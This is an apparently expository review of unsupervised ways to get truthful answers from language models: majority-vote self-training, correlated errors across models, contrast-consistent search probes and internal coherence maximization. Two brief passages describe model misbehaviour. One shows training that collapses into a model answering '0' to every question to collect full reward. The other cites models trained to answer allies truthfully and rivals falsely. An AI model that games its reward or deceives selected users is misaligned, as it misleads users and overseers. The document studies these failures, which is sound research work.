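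When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if it appears in far fewer than half the samples. Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels also do less harm on such questions. When training on AIME 2024 began, the most common answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and of ten sampled answers, one is 15, two are 12, and the other seven are all wrong and different from each other. The label is 12, which is wrong, but the seven scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

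However, the 92% makes the signal look better than it is. In this example, only wrong answers earn a reward, although one answer is correct. Training on this question alone would still teach the model to say 12.

### Why wrong labels can do so little harm

The models improved too much for training to have affected each question separately. On problems from another mathematics competition, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of its majority answers before training. Some of what it learned from questions it had labeled correctly must have helped it answer others.

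Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) examined how this happens in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines many questions into one update to the model's parameters, and they found that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

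Mistaken labels can cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions. To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update from flawed labels with the direction from correct ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For majority-vote labels, the result was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models. They also corrupted correct labels on purpose. In one version they changed labels at random, and in the other they used a rule based on length, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right:

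| Share of labels changed | Direction, random changes | Direction, changes by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 come from measurement error.) Training still moved the model in the right direction when nearly a third of the labels were wrong at random, but moved it slightly in the wrong direction when one rule produced the same number of errors. Krestnikov studied the same contrast between random and coherent errors in training text, but the evidence here is stronger. This contrast also suggests that majority-vote training should fail in subjects with widely shared misconceptions. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble there, but they tested only mathematics.

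Even in mathematics, correct labels produced a better model in the end than majority-vote labels. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label, and the accuracy of its majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. The errors in successive steps were also not quite independent and had begun to accumulate slightly faster than they would by chance.

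### Longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote rewards for much longer. At its best, the model had roughly doubled its initial accuracy on three mathematics tests it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, majority-vote training matched training on correct answers. With the third and largest, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on the correct answers to the same problems kept improving.

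The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward, because the model's answers to any given question always match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a smaller Qwen model after 846 steps on science problems. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both and received the full reward.

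The model's final answers had become coherent errors of the simplest possible kind, produced by the rule "answer 0." Training had not taught it anything false about sugar or wheels, and its working would still have been useful to a reader. A person can easily notice this collapse, but a model that settled on a different plausible wrong answer to each question would receive the same reward and look much more trustworthy.

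The runs by Wilson and colleagues may have been too short to show a collapse. They used 256 questions per step, or about 5,100 in 20 steps. Shafayat and colleagues normally used 16 per step, so the decline in their runs began after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Their small batches may also have contributed to the decline, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that it takes a few dozen questions for the shared signal to outweigh the errors.

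Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to train only on the one-third of problems where the model's answers agreed most, which delayed the collapse and required no correct answers. The second was to take all the labels from the original model, before any training, which also kept the run stable and reached about the same peak performance. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels gave a much weaker training signal, so this remedy may have a drawback. The third was to hold out 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked.

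Other researchers have tried to detect the problem on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes, and intervenes when these statistics suggest that the correct answer is losing its majority. The statistics can reveal a shift in the vote but not which answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with external tools, so that a less common answer that passes the check can beat a popular wrong one. Like the 1% of problems with known answers, these checks provide evidence from outside the model.

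### Asking several models

How much voting among different models helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

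Ding found the same pattern in a small comparison of models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Models can also share errors by failing on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and φ the correlation:

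k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine models, this gives 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so unanimity was informative, though far less than it would have been from nine independent models. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of sentences that divided the annotators.

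Agreement between models is less reliable when they make errors on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers, and the two effects add up. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.94. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the probability falls to 0.90. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.39, it falls to 0.85. An answer they agree on is still more likely to be right than an answer from one model alone, but it is wrong about two and a half times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

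Choosing models from different families does not necessarily solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

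If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe to read each model's verdict and found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A more accurate second model would usually help more than one from a different family.

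Voting also cannot help on questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 5.2% of MATH-500 questions were of this kind. It found none among 130 GPQA questions that 52 models had answered. But GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of 52 models guessing at random would almost always be right. The GPQA result is therefore little evidence of whether a vote would find the correct answer.

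Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without using labels. They paired claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' answers had accepted. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Probes trained on both claims in each pair often made this mistake, and no search for contradictions could detect it because their verdicts were consistent.

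## Contrast-consistent search: a truth probe that needs no labels

Voting and repeated sampling both start from a model's stated answers, which can be false even when its activations contain information about the truth. The model may be imitating people who believe a myth, or its training may have rewarded answers that human raters merely liked. A probe might read the truth from the activations instead, but developers usually train probes on statements that people have labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It uses the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. Coherence here means that the probe's probabilities for the two add up to one.

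### How the method works

The method needs a list of yes-or-no questions and a model whose parameters stay fixed.

1. Write out each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." Burns and colleagues call the two texts a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" text, and the average of all the "no" activations from each "no" text. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
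4. Fit a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true.

Let p₁ be the probe's probability for the "yes" text and p₂ its probability for the "no" text. Training looks for the weights that make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)²

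confidence loss = (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Each term blocks a trivial way to satisfy the other. A probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would have no consistency loss, and one that gave every text 0 would have no confidence loss. For the question about cats, the terms work out as follows:

| "Yes" text | "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
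| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last row has as low a loss as the first, although it gives the wrong answer. Reversing the probe's answers to every question also leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore find a direction that separates true texts from false ones without showing which side is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that someone has to determine this separately.

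Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggested a way to determine which side means "true" without labels. If the probe puts two claims on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the combined claim "both claims are true" is also false. Whichever side the probe puts the combined claim on should then be the false side. This works only if the probe can handle combined claims, and it works equally well for some properties other than truth, such as whether Alice believes a claim. If she believes one of two claims and rejects the other, she should also reject the claim that both are true.

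### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions, on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews and whether one sentence follows from another. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each model chose each answer equally often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The models are now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

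Two further results suggested that the probes had found something general. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the question sets. In another test, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But putting correct answers in the same place had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered its accuracy more than the falsehoods did.

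A third result made it less clear that consistency was responsible for the accuracy of contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that subtracts the "no" activations from the "yes" activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This method has no term that rewards consistent probabilities, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as contrast-consistent search.

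### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other property that divides the questions in two. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and suppose a probe gives the "yes" text probability h and the "no" text probability 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too.

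For example, here are a perfect truth probe and a probe that answers "yes" whenever the question begins with "Are":

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe ("yes" text, "no" text) | "Are" probe ("yes" text, "no" text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

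Both have a loss of 0, though the second is right only half the time, and reversing its answers would not help. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and for each of them some probe has a loss of 0.

In a second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues proved that even an imperfect probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. Their proof uses a slightly modified confidence term, but the result also holds for the original, because swapping p₁ and p₂ for any one question reverses its answer and leaves both terms of the loss the same.

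The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of a real model's activations can produce them or that training would find them. Burns and colleagues had expected few features in a model, other than truth, to satisfy the constraint. So in practice, the result depends on which features a model represents strongly enough for a probe to find.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

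Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed," chosen at random, to the end of each film review. They trained 50 probes, from different random starting points, on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Without the added words, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time. Methods based on the top principal component or on clustering also identified the word. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

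A word at the end of both texts in a pair can satisfy a constraint that requires opposite values if the word interacts with the answer, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts score 3 and −3 when they end in "Banana," but 1 and −1 when they end in "Shed." The averages are 2 for the "positive" texts and −2 for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages leaves scores of 1 and −1 for the "Banana" pairs and −1 and 1 for the "Shed" pairs. The scores in every pair are now exactly opposite, but they indicate only which word ends the texts.

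In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert at judging reviews and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of another model fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, which would not require the model to represent what she thinks.

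A third experiment removed that clue by leaving Alice's answer to the final question out of the prompt. Alice classified texts by topic but deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

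Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Laurito and colleagues confirmed the effect of random words on another model, Mistral 7B. On that model, Alice's stated opinion also left most of their probes with near-chance accuracy, but only a few probes tracked her opinion. They could not reproduce the company result on any of three models.

### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. For each pair, a program first averages the activations of the two texts. Truth's effect should largely cancel out in this average because it moves the two activations in opposite directions, while the effect of anything the texts share, such as the final word, remains. The program then groups pairs with similar averages and does the subtraction in step 3 separately within each group. In the example with "Banana" and "Shed," this would make every score 0, so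 a probe could no longer use that direction.

On film reviews, with 0.5 for chance, the repair improved the accuracy of contrast-consistent search in both experiments:

| Distraction | Trained with labels | Contrast-consistent search | With cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random final word | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The top-principal-component method improved from 0.51 to 0.81 with random words but only from 0.68 to 0.69 with Alice's opinion.

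Cluster normalization can remove a distraction only if the distraction is the same in both texts of a pair and divides the pairs into groups that a program can find. It had almost no effect when Laurito and colleagues changed the wording of the whole prompt. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that introduced the answers of a careful Professor Smith, and normalization barely changed either figure. It could also fail to rule out a probe that tracks what Professor Smith would think, because his opinion of the two texts should differ just as their truth does.

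Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked instead at the loss. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one term at a time:

| Data | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
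| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which gave the method its name, contributed little to its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, which is one way to measure salience. Truth is often one of these directions, because the two texts in a pair differ in little else.

Schouten and Bloem also explain why consistency alone does so badly. Before the probe turns its scores into probabilities, two scores are consistent if they add up to 0. Scores of 0.01 and 0.01 nearly do, but only because the direction carries almost no information. Scores of 5 and −4.9 have a larger sum but are much closer to being opposites. Schouten and Bloem therefore minimize the sum relative to the size of the scores. This turns the search into a standard linear algebra problem, with an exact solution that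 doesn't depend on a random starting point. The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. They are better at finding a feature that takes opposite values in the two texts, but if there are several such features, the method still does not single out truth.

### Negation, combination and harder tasks

A direction that represented truth in general should keep working when sentences change form. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier finding that adding negated sentences lowered the accuracy of probes trained with labels on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They had also found that contrast-consistent search performed poorly on negation.

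Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures came more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B also beat chance on claims joined by "and" or "or," though they were noticeably weaker with "or" on three topics.

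"Better than chance" is a weak standard, and the choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that, at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned version of that model, a direction that reverses for negated statements was still about as strong as the general truth direction. The general truth direction became dominant only in later layers.

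The same paper found sharper limits on multi-step tasks. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained information about the correct count, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also changed the direction and could make a probe trained without the question much less accurate at some layers.

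A model may also represent truth without using it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements in two pretrained models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, yet both models answered "False" almost every time. OLMo 2's answers were only weakly related to the truth, and Apertus's tended to favor the false statements. Probes trained on simple statements also sorted the negated ones the wrong way round. Further training corrected the models' answers.

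All these probes had labels. Contrast-consistent search faces the same difficulties, and it also has to find the right direction without any labels.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
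- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the rules of probability, gives the same verdict when someone rewords a claim, and covers combinations of claims.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write, so changing it should change the output in sensible ways.

Contrast-consistent search enforces only a small part of the coherence requirement, the relation between a claim and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein think that even full coherence would be too weak, because other properties, such as "true in the world of this novel," obey the same logic as "true." Testing the probe's accuracy can rule out that property, but only on questions whose answers we already know, and on those questions "true" usually coincides with "accepted by scientists." Uniformity matters because we want to use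 the probe on questions nobody has settled.

Researchers test the fourth requirement by pushing activations along a proposed truth direction and checking whether the output changes as it should. The evidence so far is mixed. Pushing activations this way helped in experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues but not in those by Ying and colleagues.

A state could do reasonably well on all four requirements and still not track truth where it matters most. For example, a model's representation of what scientists accept would be accurate on settled questions, mostly coherent, and useful for predicting text on many subjects. It would differ from truth only where scientists are wrong, and we could not label those cases. Similarly, Bao and colleagues think their own probes probably capture an overlap between truth and what people widely believe.

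### Why better witnesses would not help

Nothing in the training of a contrast-consistent search probe makes a high score mean "true" rather than "Alice agrees," and adding more questions cannot settle which it means. Four questions have 16 sets of answers with a loss of 0, and a fifth question raises the number to 32. Consistency on new questions would be evidence that the probe had found a stable feature, but not that the feature was truth. Witness testimony is different because we know what two witnesses are claiming when they accuse Smith. The doubt is whether their reports depend on what Smith did, and more independent witnesses with a little credibility can reduce it.

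Requiring stricter logical consistency would rule out some candidates but still leave several. Consider the claims "the bridge was overloaded," "its cables were corroded," and "both are true." Of the eight ways to label these claims true or false, four are logically possible, one for each combination of the first two labels, and logic alone can't determine which is correct. A probe that tracked random words added to the end of the claims would fail this test, because the word after the third claim need not fit the words after the first two. But any consistent set of beliefs would pass. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent many such sets, since knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps to predict what they write.

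The constraint therefore captures the form of truth without determining which statements are true. Only information about the facts can determine that. One labeled question that Alice gets wrong is evidence against a probe that follows her opinion, and no number of unlabeled questions could replace it.

Labels also have to come from cases where the truth differs from other things a probe could detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes models that had learned to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. A probe trained with correct labels, but only on conversations with allies, could not distinguish the true answer from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two were always the same. It scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, where 0 means that it ranks every false answer above every true one. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

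## Internal coherence maximization: labels chosen to fit one another

Contrast-consistent search checks only whether a probe's verdicts on two versions of one claim are consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more demanding method, internal coherence maximization, which looks for labels that fit together across hundreds of different claims. It searches for the true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can most easily predict from one another. Coherence here means this mutual predictability, plus a few rules of logic. Developers can then train the model on the labels as if people had supplied them.

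### How the search works

Suppose a prompt lists 99 solutions to mathematics problems, each marked "True" or "False," followed by one with no mark. If the marks show which solutions are correct, a model that can tell good solutions from bad ones has a good chance of guessing the missing mark. If the marks are random, it can only guess blindly. Wen and colleagues hide each label in turn and add up the results:

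mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The total is highest when a single concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, explains all the labels.

Marking everything "True" also makes the labels easy to predict. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.99 when all 100 are "True," and 0.9 when all 100 are correct. The log probabilities sum to about −1.0 and −10.5, so the useless all-"True" labels score higher.

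Wen and colleagues therefore add rules of consistency. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. The full score is:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

They usually set α to 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions quite weak. If the 100 solutions formed 50 conflicting pairs, marking them all "True" would cost 100 points, because the formula counts each pair twice. But it would gain about 477 points in predictability. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly:

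1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it whichever label the model finds likelier in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try each consistent combination of the two and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

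Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. At the start, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 10 points, and this falls to about 0.04% after 1,000 steps. This technique, called simulated annealing, lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on and settle on a final set later. Even when Wen and colleagues started with eight wrong labels, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

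Unlike contrast-consistent search, the method can also draw on what the model has learned about how people use the words "True" and "False," which helps it avoid reversing every label. Two of the claims in an example by Wen and colleagues are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The model assigns a higher probability to both being true than to both being false.

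### Matching human labels

The method did nearly as well as correct labels on three tasks. One was to judge solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Another was to judge answers to TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. The third was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models with each kind of label:

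| Task | Correct labels | Internal coherence maximization | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

On a fourth task, Alpaca, the model had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Its accuracy was 68.0% when trained on the method's labels and 65.5% when trained on crowd workers' labels. Each crowd worker label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four, so this comparison shows only that the method can beat rather noisy human labels.

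The gender result is interesting because people are bad at the task. Five annotators judged 100 pairs of posts and were right only 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model, so human labels would have held it back. Wen and colleagues chose the task to measure an ability the model already had, not to improve its guesses about gender.

They also trained models on correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to match the accuracy of the method's own labels, and these models did substantially worse. This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that random errors do less harm than errors produced by a shared rule. But the mistakes in the method's labels probably follow the model's own understanding of the task, so they don't obscure the pattern the model relies on elsewhere. For the same reason, training on these labels is unlikely to correct mistakes in that understanding.

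Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The original search needs many labeled examples in one prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs, as Anthropic acknowledges. For the assistant, they used a variant that divides the data into parts, trains a model on the labels for all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses this way and used them to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, to guide the assistant's further training.

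The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, did the scoring, so the comparison measures which responses that model scored higher. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained with 5,000 human labels was better on average. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

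Wen and colleagues tested the method on a task they designed to be impossible. They supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, and had a model label which of two poems was better. The labels were no better than random guesses. The preference was not what they call "salient" to the model, meaning that nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to it, so making the labels agree with one another could not reveal it.

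### Simpler methods that do as well

A model may do badly on a task just because it doesn't understand what it is supposed to do. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a few examples help when their labels are random. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a percentage point of that reached with correct labels. Across the datasets, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled ones.

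Bootstrapping, which uses a model's answers from one round as the examples for the next, closed most of the remaining gap. The model first labeled some claims without examples. Those labels became the examples in eight-example prompts, and the resulting labels became the examples in longer prompts. With a program removing contradictions after each round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the model was prompted and 91% to 99% when it was fine-tuned.

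Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones, but it does not search for the most predictable set. It is also much faster. The full search took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Part of the original improvement may have come from a flaw in the prompts, which ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the next word, so after a prompt like "The capital of France is ", they tend to predict a number. Removing the space made the models somewhat better without any training.

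The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem: according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the program's consistency rule used the correct labels. It required answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, the program had to label these four answers either all true or all false. If the model identified just one of them as false, the program could get the other three right too.

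Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to 46% before the program finished. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. They report that other researchers had similar problems, although one of the original authors reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model.

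More data widened the gap between the simple methods and fine-tuning on correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. A large training set can teach a model something new, whereas a small one may mainly show it which of its abilities to use.

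### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. The model can calculate it one answer at a time:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

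An ideal code based on the model's probabilities could record the set of answers in a number of bits equal to minus its coherence, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. A short description means only that the model assigns the answers high probability. The definition also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of real language models.

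Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two questions about which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. The model gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Taken separately, mustard is a better guess than mayo for the burger, at 0.35 to 0.3, and ketchup is a better guess than mayo for the fries by the same margin. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 0.175, while mayo on both has 0.3. The first pair has a coherence of −2.51 and the second has −1.74, so maximizing coherence selects mayo for both.

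The example also shows that choosing the most coherent set can lower accuracy, by which Qiu and colleagues mean how many answers are right on average. If the table describes the person's real habits, mayo on both is right about each sauce 30% of the time, while mustard with ketchup is right 35% of the time. Mayo on both is the most coherent set and has the best chance of being entirely right, but it gets fewer answers right on average.

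Unlike this measure, mutual predictability scores how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree closely when there are many questions, but they can differ. In the table, anyone who uses mayo on one food uses it on the other, so each answer predicts the other perfectly. Even if only one person in 1,000 used mayo, the pair would still get a perfect mutual predictability score, while its joint probability would be 0.001 and its description about 10 bits long. A conspiracy theory whose parts all imply one another could score highly for the same reason.

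### What the accuracy bound proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that a short description limits how misleading a sample of labeled questions can be. Let L be the length in bits of the description of a set of answers, and let N be the number of questions, drawn at random, for which someone has supplied the correct answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies:

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labeled ones| ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

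Suppose the description takes 100 bits and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 labeled questions, the overall accuracy is within about 10 percentage points of the accuracy on those questions. With 1,000 it is within 32 points, and with 100 the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust coherent answers when there are no labels. It applies equally to a coherent set of falsehoods, which would usually do badly on the labeled questions and, by the theorem, on the rest. The labels show which set of answers is better, and coherence makes it less likely that a set matches the labels by luck.

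In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best model for measuring description length, if the goal is to maximize a particular lower bound on accuracy, is the one whose probabilities come closest to the process that generates the true answers. They then argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. That step is an assumption about the corpus, and it is the weakest part of the argument because pretraining fits a model to what people write, whether or not it is true.

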